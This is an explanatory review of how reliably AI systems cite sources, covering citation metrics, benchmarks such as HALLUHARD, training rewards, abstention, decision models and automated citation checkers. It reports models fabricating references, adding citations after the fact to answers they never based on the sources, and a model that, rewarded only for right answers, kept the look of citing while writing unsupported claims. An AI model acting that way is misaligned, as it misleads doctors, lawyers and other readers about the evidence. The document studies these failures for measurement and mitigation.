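| "Tarvolin is safe to combine with blood thinners." | 3 | No | 0 of 1 |

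Two of the three sentences have full support, so recall is 67%. Three of the five citations count, so precision is 60%. In the first sentence, the citation to passage 3 doesn't count because passage 1 gives the dose by itself. In the second, both citations count because each passage supports half of the sentence.

A system could raise its recall by citing all four passages after every sentence, but that would lower its precision. Neither rate measures how good the answer is, since an answer that copied the four passages and cited each one correctly would score 100% on both. ALCE therefore grades correctness separately.

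### Whether the model used the source

Both rates can also be perfect when the model ignored its passages, so they do not measure citation faithfulness. Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 2024 model from Cohere, and found that up to 57% of its citations in one setting were unfaithful. The model had apparently added them to fit an answer it had already formed, which the researchers call post-rationalisation. The 57% figure is the highest they found, not a typical rate.

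Van Dort and Heuss examined the internals of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, to see what makes it cite. They asked it simple questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", each once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant document of the same form. After answering, the model tended to write an opening bracket, the start of a citation, if the document was relevant, and a full stop if it wasn't.

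The two researchers then copied activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, from one run into the other. They measured how far this shifted the model's preference between the bracket and the full stop:

score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

Each term in the score is the model's preference for the bracket over the full stop. If that preference is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one, and copying one activation from the relevant run into the irrelevant run raises it to 1, the score is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, which means that activation alone restores half of the difference.

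The decision to cite depended on many parts of the network together. Disrupting one part could remove more than 60% of the effect, but restoring one part usually brought back only 10% to 30%. An important early step was matching names. The model processed "Uganda" in the document and again in the question, and its activation at the second "Uganda" carried information about whether the name had already appeared. Copying that one activation between runs was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question was the same in both. The activation where the model wrote the answer, "Kampala", was not among the most decisive, which is surprising if the model cites a document because it took the answer from it.

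Changing the strength of these parts gave further evidence that citing and answering are partly separate processes. When van Dort and Heuss amplified them by 20%, the model added more than 90% of the citations it had missed, with almost no effect on whether its answers were correct. Weakening a stricter selection of parts removed 9 of 13 wrong citations. On harder questions that needed several documents, similar amplification raised the share of answers citing exactly the right documents only from 0.1% to 2.4%.

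If other models work the same way, matching names would be a serious weakness in medicine and law, where many documents about the same drug or statute don't answer the question. But the evidence comes from one small model and mostly from single-fact questions. The researchers also did not trace how the model produces the answer, so they could not directly show how much the two processes overlap.

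### Cited claims in longer conversations

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, February 2026) tests how reliable citations are when a user asks follow-up questions. The benchmark has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, medical guidelines and research papers, and 200 on programming. Most of the legal questions come from an earlier study of commercial research tools, and 50 imitate past California bar exams. One asks whether a witness can testify that a mechanic accused of assault had said, the night before, that he was going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. GPT-5-mini wrote the exam-style medical questions from guidelines published before 2023.

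After each answer, another model reads the conversation and asks a natural follow-up question, until the tested model has answered three times. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims. To limit costs, the team used 100 opening questions in each subject except programming and sampled five claims per answer, for up to 1,500 claims per model and subject.

An automatic judge built on GPT-5-mini then checked each claim. It searched for the cited source in up to five rounds, opened web pages and PDFs, and selected up to about 1,500 words of relevant text. It assessed separately whether the source existed as cited and whether the source supported the claim. If the result was inconclusive, a model with web search checked the claim instead. A claim counted as a hallucination if it failed either test.

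In law, a citation with the wrong year or page number fails the first test even if the case is real, and a source that only partly supports the claim fails the second. A true claim with a bad citation therefore counts as a hallucination, but the judge skips claims that have no citation.

Two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims from ten answers about research papers. They agreed with each other on 93.5% of the references and 92.5% of the content. The automatic judge agreed with their joint verdict on 97.0% of the references and 87.9% of the content. Two other automatic methods reached 84.9% and 81.8% on content. Because the judge disagreed with the students on about one content verdict in eight, the large differences between models are more reliable than the exact rates. The comparison also did not test the judge on court decisions or clinical guidelines.

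These are the shares of cited claims that failed in law and medicine, averaged over the three answers:

| Model | Legal cases | Medical guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 77.3% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5 | 52.8% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.4% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 33.5% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 35.6% | 48.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67.1% | 95.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51.8% | 86.1% |
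| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33.0% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Reasoner | 55.7% | 88.1% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 70.0% | 95.0% |
| GLM-4.7 Thinking | 67.7% | 90.9% |

Opus 4.5's average failure rate across all four subjects fell from 60.0% without web search to 30.2% with it, the lowest in the study. These averages combine the share of failed claims in three subjects with the share of programming answers that had at least one error. For the three subjects alone, the average share of failed claims fell from 71.5% to 30.6%.

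Web search helped much more in medicine than in law. Opus 4.5's failure rate fell by 56 percentage points in medicine and 12 in law, and GPT-5.2 Thinking did not improve in law. A likely reason is that well-known American cases appear in many texts, so models remember them fairly well, while the details of a clinical guideline may appear only in the guideline itself. Even a failure rate of 29.2% per claim is high for anyone who relies on whole answers. If each answer had five claims and failures were independent, 82% of answers would contain at least one failed claim, though the real share is probably lower because failures tend to cluster in the same answers.

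### Real sources, unsupported content

Fan and colleagues also separated bad references from unsupported content, though only for the questions about research papers. The last column of this table is the overall failure rate minus the share of claims with a bad reference, which leaves the share of claims that cited a real source correctly but misreported it.

| Model | Bad reference | Unsupported content | Unsupported content only |
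|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 22.6% |

Web search removed most of the bad references for both models. It also halved the share of claims in which Opus 4.5 misreported a real source, but hardly changed that share for GPT-5.2. One difference is that Opus 4.5 cited more encyclopedia-style pages, while GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found, so a model may have a paper's title and abstract but have to guess at its details.

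The judge caught one such claim about SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions for testing models. A model wrote that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the right paper, but under the paper's criteria, the answers to the questions must not change over time.

### What changes over a conversation

In law, medicine and research, the failure rate rose as the conversation went on. The model's earlier answers are part of the input for its next one, so it can build on a mistake or cite the same bad source again. In the research conversations, GPT-5.2 repeated 34 of the 166 incorrect references from its first answers (20%). Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256 (4%), so repeated references can explain only a small part of any increase in its failure rate. Follow-up questions may also get more specific, which makes them harder to answer from memory. In programming, the rate fell because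 users' questions narrowed from building a whole program to fixing one function.

More reasoning before the answer had mixed effects. With web search off, GPT-5.2's failure rate on legal cases was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. Both models cited more sources as they reasoned more, which gave them more chances to get one wrong.

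Newer models do not always cite better than the ones they replace. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) measured how often models made up references in academic writing. The rate fell from 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for its successor, GPT-5-mini, but rose from 48.8% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Haiku 4.5. Haiku 4.5 also cited less well-known papers, with a median of 362 citations, compared with 743 for Haiku 3.5. Models probably reproduce details of obscure papers less accurately, which may partly explain the increase. All the models in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier, so their failure rates are not estimates for the strongest models of late 2026.

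### Rewarding supported claims

Training can improve a model's answers while making its citations worse. Chen and colleagues showed this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that they taught to search medical guidelines, a database of drugs and diseases, and PubMed abstracts. They first trained it on 38,000 worked examples, keeping only those with a correct answer and well-supported claims. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model made eight attempts at each question and training made the high-scoring attempts more likely.

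One version received a reward only for the right final answer. Its accuracy rose from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of claims with no citation, or with one that did not support them, rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. Chen and colleagues call this the fabrication rate, although most of these claims need not cite invented sources. Writing an answer from memory is easier than finding evidence for each claim, and the reward was the same for both. The model kept the format of searching and citing it had learned from the examples, but wrote more of the content from memory.

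In one of the study's examples, both approaches led to the right treatment. The patient was a 62-year-old man with newly diagnosed diabetes who had had a heart attack two years earlier. The version with the simple reward retrieved one guideline and correctly recommended metformin with empagliflozin. It then wrote, from memory, that a trial had found a 38% reduction in major cardiovascular events. The real figure was 14%, and 38% was the reduction in cardiovascular deaths. Only one of its three supporting claims came from a retrieved passage, and the other two had no citation. A careful reader could have noticed the missing citations, but a doctor who trusted the explanation would have overestimated the benefit.

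To prevent this, Chen and colleagues made the reward for a right answer depend on its evidence:

*R* = *a* × *g* + 0.2*v* + 0.5*f* − 0.1*c*

Here *a* is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. An entailment model scores each claim from 0 to 1 against each passage cited for it, and the claim's highest score is used. If every claim scores above 0.7, *g* is 1 and *f* is the average score. Otherwise, *g* is 0 and *f* is −0.5. The variable *v* is the share of searches that returned relevant text, and *c* is the number of searches as a share of the maximum. The last term discourages the answering model from collecting and citing many passages on the chance that one supports a claim.

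Suppose three attempts each use half of the allowed searches, and all the searches return relevant text:

| Attempt | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, claims score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 | 1 + 0.2 + 0.45 − 0.05 | 1.60 |
| Right answer, claims score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.30 | 0 + 0.2 − 0.25 − 0.05 | −0.10 |
| Wrong answer, claims score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 | 0 + 0.2 + 0.45 − 0.05 | 0.60 |

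Because it contains one unsupported claim, the second attempt gets no reward for its right answer and scores lower than a wrong answer with good support. The model therefore cannot offset one invented claim with several supported ones.

The effect was large. This table compares the three versions, with a last column for a test in which passages retrieved for unrelated questions replaced the model's own:

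| Training | Correct answers | Uncited or unsupported claims | Correct answers with unrelated passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 69.6% | 16.5% | 61.3% |
| Examples, then reward for right answers | 74.6% | 31.8% | 69.4% |
| Examples, then reward for supported right answers | 75.1% | 4.7% | 58.5% |

The new reward cut unsupported claims to 4.7% without lowering accuracy. When the team rewarded support but still gave full credit for unsupported right answers, the rate was 12.8%, so it mattered that credit for a right answer depended on support. A model twice the size, with 14 billion parameters, showed the same pattern, with rates of 15.2%, 30.5% and 4.3%. GPT-4o, using the same search tools but without this training, had a rate of 8.8% and answered 84.3% of the questions correctly. The training therefore improved the small model's citations more than its medical knowledge.

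GPT-5.5 judged the claims in these tests, while a different model had given the rewards in training. That makes it less likely that the trained model had only learned to score well with its training grader. Physicians who checked a sample largely agreed with GPT-5.5. Entailment models can still miss a misleading emphasis or an omitted caveat. Chen and colleagues also tested only models much smaller than today's leading ones.

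The test with unrelated passages comes closer to measuring citation faithfulness. The model trained with the simple reward lost only 5 points when given unrelated passages, so most of its answers had not depended on the evidence. The model trained with the new reward lost 17 points, so the passages did influence its answers overall, though individual citations could still be unfaithful. But when the search fails, the model with better citations gives the right answer less often than the other, by 11 points in this test.

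## Saying that no source supports an answer

Suppose a doctor instead asked whether an 80-year-old can take tarvolin with a blood thinner. None of the four passages in the earlier prompt mentions blood thinners, so the model should say that the sources do not cover this. The doctor then knows to look elsewhere. But a model can easily combine a passage that gives a dose for this age group with another that recommends a kidney test, and produce an answer that sounds complete.

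A system should also decline a question with a false premise, such as one about a statute that does not exist, and ask for the missing fact when a question leaves out one that decides the answer. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, point out that people without a lawyer may leave out such facts because they don't know which ones matter. They cite research by Yang and colleagues in which models silently assumed the missing facts and answered anyway 41.1% of the time.

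### Related passages that do not contain the answer

A passage can be about the right topic without answering the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls retrieved text sufficient if it supports a plausible, definite answer, and insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. In one example, the question is what country Ali lives in. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient.

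Unlike an entailment check, this test needs no draft answer, so a system can run it before the model writes anything. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example in its prompt, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases. But text can be sufficient to answer a question and still be false, like the fake studies of bixonimania.

Models declined to answer less often when they were given retrieved passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Part of this drop is expected, because the passages answered some of the questions. But Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, report that Gemma, a smaller Google model, answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no passages and 66.1% wrongly with passages that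 were insufficient to answer them. Questions on which the search fails may also be harder, so the passages may not account for the whole increase. Joren and colleagues suggest that any retrieved text makes a model more confident, but they did not test that explanation.

An agent that can search again may find the missing information instead of declining to answer. Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* gives an example in which someone asks for the specifications of the server used in a project. The project's documents give only the server's ID, so the system has to look up that ID in a second database. The system still needs a rule for when to stop searching and decline.

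The strictest rule is to decline whenever the passages are insufficient. That would lose some correct answers, because the leading models in Joren and colleagues' study were right on 35% to 62% of such questions, mostly from memory and sometimes by luck on a yes-or-no question. In medicine and law the loss may be acceptable, since a reader cannot check those answers against the passages. Joren and colleagues preferred a softer rule that combined the sufficiency test with the model's own estimate of whether it was right. Depending on the model, this raised the share of given answers that were correct by at most 2% to 10%. Training models on examples answered with "I don't know" worked less well, and the trained models still gave wrong answers more often than they declined. All of the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier.

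### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models keep guessing because the usual tests reward it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give credit for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess can therefore only help. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If a model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

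*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Declining scores zero, so answering pays only if *p* is greater than *t*. These are the expected scores for four levels of confidence:

| Chance of being right | No penalty | 1 point off (*t* = 50%) | 3 points off (*t* = 75%) | 9 points off (*t* = 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | −0.50 | −2.00 | −6.50 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
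| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini is ahead by two points. If each right answer adds a point and each wrong answer subtracts one, o4-mini scores −51 out of 100 and GPT-5-thinking-mini scores −4, slightly below the 0 it would get by declining every question.

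Retrieval does not remove this incentive, because under the usual scoring, guessing still scores better than declining to answer when the search finds nothing useful. This argument gives the direction of the effect but not its size. Some evidence is consistent with it. Lou and Shin cite a 2025 study by Kirichenko and colleagues in which training models to reason worsened their abstention by 24% on average. Chen and colleagues' small medical model also made more unsupported claims after training that rewarded only correct answers.

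### Removing the right holding

Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested what models do when the right legal authority is missing. The test builds on CaseHOLD, a set of excerpts from US court opinions. A holding is what a court decided on a point of law, and judges often state it in brackets after they cite a case. CaseHOLD deletes that statement, and the model must pick the holding the judge wrote from five options. The four wrong options come from other citations and have similar wording.

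Demir added a sixth option, "none", for when none of the holdings fits. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, a similar holding from another case replaced the right one, so "none" became the correct answer. In one of these items, a court cited *In re Bernal* when it refused to create a remedy that looked fairer in hindsight. All six ordinary language models in the test picked the replacement, a holding about claims and remedies pursued too late. Three of the four decision models picked "none".

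A decision model is built on a language model, but instead of writing text, it returns a probability for each option in a fixed list. The user supplies the list, along with a document and a question. The model can also estimate whether a statement is true or place something on a scale (Willison, 2026, *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*). Developers aim for calibrated probabilities, so that about 80% of the answers given a probability of 80% are right. The company TypeSafe released the first such model, Jev, in September 2026. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) sent it 346,009 requests for under $10. TypeSafe's founder, Almeida, wrote in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (2026) that it "can't hallucinate". Jev cannot invent a case, because it only chooses from a list, but it can choose the wrong option.

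The first column of results in the table comes from the original five-option test, and the next two come from the version with a sixth option.

| Model | Right on the original test | Picked a holding when none was right | Declined when one was right | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Decision models** | | | | |
| Jev 1.14 | 78.3% | 30.1% | 26.2% | $0.035 |
| d1-ultra | 84.9% | 41.0% | 9.5% | $0.021 |
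| pplx-decider v1.2 | 88.1% | 56.5% | 1.8% | $0.012 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 72.2% | 60.8% | 9.5% | $0.058 |
| **Ordinary language models** | | | | |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.8% | 4.2% | $0.659 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 74.6% | 61.6% | 7.0% | $0.065 |
| Mistral Small 2603 | 70.9% | 65.1% | 7.7% | $0.234 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 77.6% | 67.1% | 2.8% | $0.077 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 75.2% | 81.1% | 2.6% | $0.066 |
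| GPT-4o-mini | 67.4% | 85.6% | 2.1% | $0.084 |

The ordinary models picked a holding in 38% to 86% of the items that had no right one. Jev did so least often, but it also declined about a quarter of the items it could have answered. Gemini 3.8 Flash balanced these two errors best by default, at a much higher price. Users of a decision model can adjust the balance by changing how probable "none" must be before the system declines. When Demir set pplx-decider to decline wrongly as often as Gemini, it recognised 57.7% of the items without a right holding, up from 43.5% at its default and not far below Gemini's 62.2%.

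The ordinary models are cheap and much less capable than the strongest models of late 2026, and those with adjustable reasoning ran at the lowest setting above none. More reasoning could change the results in either direction. It lowered GPT-5.2's failure rate on legal citations in Fan and colleagues' tests, but the study by Kirichenko and colleagues suggests that it makes models worse at abstaining. The multiple-choice format also matters because every question included a reminder that "none" was possible, whereas a model drafting a brief gets no such reminder and can make up a case. In practice, authority can also be missing for reasons the test leaves out, such as a higher court having overruled the case. The percentages are therefore better for comparing these models than for predicting how often a legal research tool will cite the wrong case.

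Recognising famous cases probably contributed little to the models' scores. Shown only a citation, Gemini picked the right holding 74.4% of the time, so it knew much of the case law. But no model's score fell by more than 5.7 points when the names and citations in a passage were replaced with fictitious ones.

Models have the same difficulty with medical questions. In *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replaced the right answer with "none of the above" in 2,382 clinical questions. Accuracy fell for 21 of 23 models, none of which could reason before answering. Jev 1.14 dropped from 77.7% to 66.3%. In a separate test, the team kept the right answer and added an option to abstain. Jev used it on fewer than 5% of questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose by at most half a point.

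### Accepting an answer only when two models agree

Two models that make different mistakes can check each other. What Demir calls an agreement gate accepts an answer only if an ordinary model and a decision model choose the same option, and a person reviews the rest. Pairing Gemini 3.8 Flash with pplx-decider cut wrong citations from 18.4% of all items to 9.4% and added about 1% to the cost.

The gate also increased needless reviews, in which an item went to a person although the right holding was on the list, from 3.0% to 12.7%. The reviewer's total workload is larger, because it also includes the items that the models were right to flag. The share of correct outcomes, which counts a flag as correct when no holding fits, hardly changed, at 78.0% compared with 78.5%. The gate sent some of Gemini's right answers to review, but the wrong answers it newly caught roughly offset these in the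 total.

Pairing GLM 5.3 Flash with pplx-decider also gave fewer wrong citations than Gemini alone (12.8% of items), at about a ninth of Gemini's cost. No gate can catch an error that both models make, and the remaining 9.4% are all errors of this kind.

### How cautious to be

A wrong citation can end in a sanction, while a needless review costs someone a few minutes in a database. Suppose a wrong citation is *k* times as costly. For a candidate with probability *p* of being right, citing it has an expected cost of *k*(1 − *p*), and declining it has an expected cost of *p*. Citing is cheaper if

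*p* > *k*/(*k* + 1)

This is the rule from Kalai and colleagues with a penalty of *k* points. If the two errors are equally bad, the system should cite anything more likely right than wrong. If a wrong citation is five times as bad as the other error, the system needs to be 83% sure before citing, and if it is ten times as bad, 91% sure.

Demir scores whole systems in the same way, multiplying wrong citations by *k* and adding needless reviews. For every 100 items, the results above give these costs, counted in needless reviews:

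| Cost of a wrong citation | Gemini alone | Gemini with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1 | 21.4 | 22.1 |
| *k* = 5 | 95.0 | 59.7 |
| *k* = 10 | 187.0 | 106.7 |

The gate is worth using once a wrong citation does slightly more harm than a needless review. At *k* = 10, the best policy for most pairs of models was stricter still, sending more than half of all items to review and cutting wrong citations to about 2% or less. Demir knows of no measured value of *k* for legal research and leaves the choice to the lawyer or firm, since an appellate brief carries more risk than a first look at a question.

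The formula works only if answers given a probability of 91% are right 91% of the time. In Du and colleagues' medical tests, Jev's answers with a probability of at least 90% were right only about 80% of the time. Asking Jev about each option separately and rescaling the results raised this to between 90% and 97%, but far fewer answers then passed the threshold. For another decision model, D3-27B, the same change made the answers above the threshold less accurate. Ordinary models can also be overconfident when asked how sure they are. In a pilot by Demir, GPT-6 Luna gave its wrong picks an average confidence of 91% when no holding was right. Developers therefore have to choose the threshold using questions from the system's own field with known answers.

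Those questions should also lack a right answer about as often as real ones do. Demir's test fixed that share at 31%. If a system's search misses the right case more often than that, the same threshold will let more wrong citations through.

Many law firms cannot send client documents to an outside service, so Demir trained Qwen3-8B, a small model that runs on a firm's own hardware, to imitate Jev's probabilities on 10,000 items. Before training, the model declined to pick a holding in 58.1% of the items that had a correct one. After about 90 minutes of training on one graphics card, it declined in 24.6% of those items and picked a holding in 31.2% of the items that had no correct one, almost the same as Jev. A version trained on the correct answers instead was more accurate overall (74.9% compared with 63.8%), but it picked a holding in 38.1% of the items that had no correct one.

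## Checking the draft against its sources

Models often answer when they should decline, so some systems also check the finished draft. They split the draft into claims, find evidence for each one, judge whether the evidence supports it, and correct or delete any unsupported claims. Researchers use the same steps to grade AI answers, and most of the evidence on how well such checks work comes from that grading.

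In 2023, Sewon Min and colleagues published FActScore, an early version of this check. It split AI-written biographies into short facts and compared each one with Wikipedia. According to Rao and colleagues, the share of facts that were supported fell from 80% for well-known subjects to 16% for obscure ones. SAFE, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2024, used Google searches instead of Wikipedia, so it could check claims on many more topics.

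### One sentence, four claims

Suppose a model has the four passages about tarvolin and writes: "An 80-year-old should start tarvolin at 2.5 mg twice a day after a kidney test, because the drug can damage the kidneys." A checker could handle the sentence like this:

| Claim | Closest passage | Verdict | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting dose is 2.5 mg at a time. | "Patients over 75 start tarvolin at 2.5 mg once a day." | Supported | Keep |
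| The patient takes it twice a day. | The same passage | Contradicted | Change to "once a day" |
| The patient needs a kidney test first. | "Test kidney function before the first dose of tarvolin." | Supported | Keep |
| Tarvolin can damage the kidneys. | "The kidneys remove most tarvolin from the body." | Not addressed | Delete |

The corrected sentence is "An 80-year-old should start tarvolin at 2.5 mg once a day after a kidney test." The deleted claim may be true, but it isn't in any of the passages. A careless checker could easily approve it, because the closest passage mentions both tarvolin and the kidneys.

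### Splitting the draft

A claim that joins two facts can pass when the evidence supports only one of them. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that reports both a new economic stimulus and a fall in unemployment to 3.8%, checked against an article that supports only the stimulus. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found this mistake repeatedly in its analysis of a checker's errors. Asking a language model to repair a badly split sentence doesn't always help, because the model can create new joined claims while separating the old ones.

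Splitting a sentence too finely can remove a condition. In the earlier Westmark example, the sentence "A tenant who rents a shop has 14 days to appeal" is correct. But if the checker shortens it to "A tenant has 14 days to appeal", it may reject a correct sentence or approve a rule that is wrong for home tenants. To prevent this, *The Warrant Gap* (2026) tested a prompt that requires every name, number, date and qualifier to appear in one of the split facts. The model then checks each fact again with the whole claim in view.

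Current models are good at splitting simple texts into separate claims. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers read 410 claims that a model had split from 15 answers. One claim misstated the answer it came from, and 13 made no sense without the surrounding text. Most of those answers were encyclopedia-style, though, and legal rules contain many more conditions and exceptions.

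### Finding evidence, judging it and repairing the draft

The simplest check compares each claim with the passage that the draft cites for it. A checker can also compare the claim with everything the system retrieved, or run a new search. This finds more support, but the checker may then approve a claim based on a document that the draft doesn't cite. The cited passage still needs its own check, because otherwise the reader could be left with a wrong citation.

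A language model usually gives the verdict, although a decision model could do it more cheaply because the list of possible verdicts is short. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses a model's verdicts only to set up and test its filter. For new answers, it computes a score from embeddings:

score = the highest value, over all passages, of cos(question, passage) × cos(claim, passage)

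The system removes claims that score below a threshold, which the researchers set using examples with known verdicts. This is fast, but the score only measures whether a passage is about the same thing as the claim, so "twice a day" and "once a day" would probably score almost the same against the tarvolin guideline.

A sentence rewritten to fix a failed claim is new text, so it needs another check. Deleting text can also cause errors, because it can change the meaning of what remains. For example, a draft might describe tarvolin as safe for older patients unless they take blood thinners. If the checker deletes only the unsupported exception, the answer becomes more dangerous because it now implies that the drug is safe for older patients who take blood thinners.

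### Does the web page exist?

A checker can test whether a source exists before reading it. Rao and colleagues released a program, urlhealth, that automates their test of dead links against the Wayback Machine. It labels each address as live, dead, probably fabricated, or unknown. The last label is for unclear responses, for example when a site blocks automated requests.

In an April 2026 study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate of fabricated web addresses (3.0%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro's research agent had the highest (13.3%). Between 5% and 18% of cited addresses failed to load, whatever the reason. The Gemini agent cited 113 addresses per question, more than any other system. With ordinary web search, the same model fabricated 4.8%. OpenAI's research agent fabricated only 3.5%, so the high rate is not common to all research agents. For four other OpenAI models, none of the dead addresses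 had an archived copy, so those models may have written some addresses from memory instead of copying them from search results.

The study also put 2,177 questions from experts in 32 fields to three models. In health and medicine, 10.8% of the addresses failed to load, compared with 8.2% across all fields:

| Model | All fields | Health and medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.4% | 17.4% |
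| GPT-5.1 | 8.5% | 7.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.2% | 5.3% |

Most of the difference comes from Claude, and GPT-5.1 did slightly better in medicine than elsewhere. These figures count all dead links, whether or not they were fabricated. Health organisations often move or withdraw pages when guidance changes, so many of the dead links may once have worked.

Dead links became rare when the models could run the program urlhealth on their own citations and replace the bad ones. On 435 of the questions, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The share was still 7.5% for the smaller GPT-5-nano, because it kept proposing addresses that urlhealth had already flagged.

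The true rates after checking are probably a little higher than reported, because the program could not classify 10% to 20% of the addresses. When the researchers opened 600 unclassified addresses from the earlier test in a real browser, 11% were dead. At that rate, about 2% of the addresses from GPT-5.1 and Claude would be dead but not counted.

### Gaps in the archive

The test will count a hospital's leaflet as fabricated if the hospital removed it before the Wayback Machine saved a copy. It can also count an invented address as one that once existed, because some websites show a general page for any address, and the archive may have saved that page under the invented one.

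Rao and colleagues call their fabrication rates lower bounds, and *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same term for a similar test. The term is doubtful because missing copies raise the count. Rao and colleagues argue that they undercounted because they left out pages that refused access to their program. But 99.7% of such pages worked in their own browser test, so leaving them out can have hidden very few fabrications. The rates are better read as estimates that could be too high or too low.

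A live link shows only that a page exists, so a test for dead links can pass citations that don't support the claim. In *OpenBioRQ*, one AI judge found that 41.2% of the real papers cited by DeepSeek-V4 fully supported the claim and another 45.8% partly did. The judge found full support in only 29.8% of the real papers cited by Qwen3.6.

### Does the case or paper exist?

Many citations have no web address, so the checker has to look up a title, an author or a case number. A web search can go wrong because people copy references, including invented ones. *CiteAnchor* (2026) describes an invented survey of language models that is cited on web pages but listed in no catalogue. Three checking methods using GPT-5.6 Luna failed on it, and one treated a page that repeated the reference as evidence that the paper existed. The same could happen in law, since the invented case *Varghese v. China Southern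 Airlines* appears in the real federal ruling that punished lawyers for citing it.

Checking an identifier is stricter, but it can fail too. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter (2026) examined 9,012 references in 50 survey papers about language models and found 13 fabricated ones. Nine of the 13 mixed details of real papers with invented ones, and two of those nine carried the correct identifier of the paper they distorted. One of these two had the correct identifier for "Self-Refine" but listed invented authors and added "with GPT-4" to the title. Automatically comparing authors caught only two of the nine.

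A checker can badly overcount untraceable references. İlter's first attempt, in January 2026, reported that 17.0% of the references could not be traced, but the new rate is 0.14%. The first program read the references from PDF files, where lost spaces and stray text broke valid identifiers. None of the references it flagged turned out to be fabricated. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, found similar problems in five current tools, along with incomplete databases and inconsistent results.

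A language model that can search the web avoids some of these mistakes. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, used one to judge citations that open models had written in law, medicine and science. On a first set of 50, database lookups alone gave the right verdict for 46% of citations, and adding the AI judge raised this to 96%. But 88% of those citations were real, so a checker that approved everything would have been right 88% of the time. On a harder set of 150, the judge found 78% of the fabricated citations, and 78% of the citations it called fabricated were. Naboulsi labelled all the citations alone, so these figures depend on one person's judgement.

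The judge was also inconsistent over time. It labeled 36.9% of the first 16,500 citations fabricated and 49.1% of the next 7,500, although both groups contained nearly the same mix of models and questions. It began to search less during the second group, but the share it labeled fabricated stayed near 50% even after it was searching as much as before. A developer who tests such a checker only at the start would not notice a change like this.

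### Accurate judgments without support

A checker has to read a source to test whether it supports a claim. In *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (September 2026) did this with reports of 97 randomised trials on preventing mental disorders. The trials came from a Cochrane review, a summary of medical evidence that follows strict rules. GPT-5, o3-mini and GPT-3.5 judged each trial's risk of bias, meaning the risk that the way the researchers ran the trial distorted its result. The models filled in the same form as the human reviewers and explained each answer.

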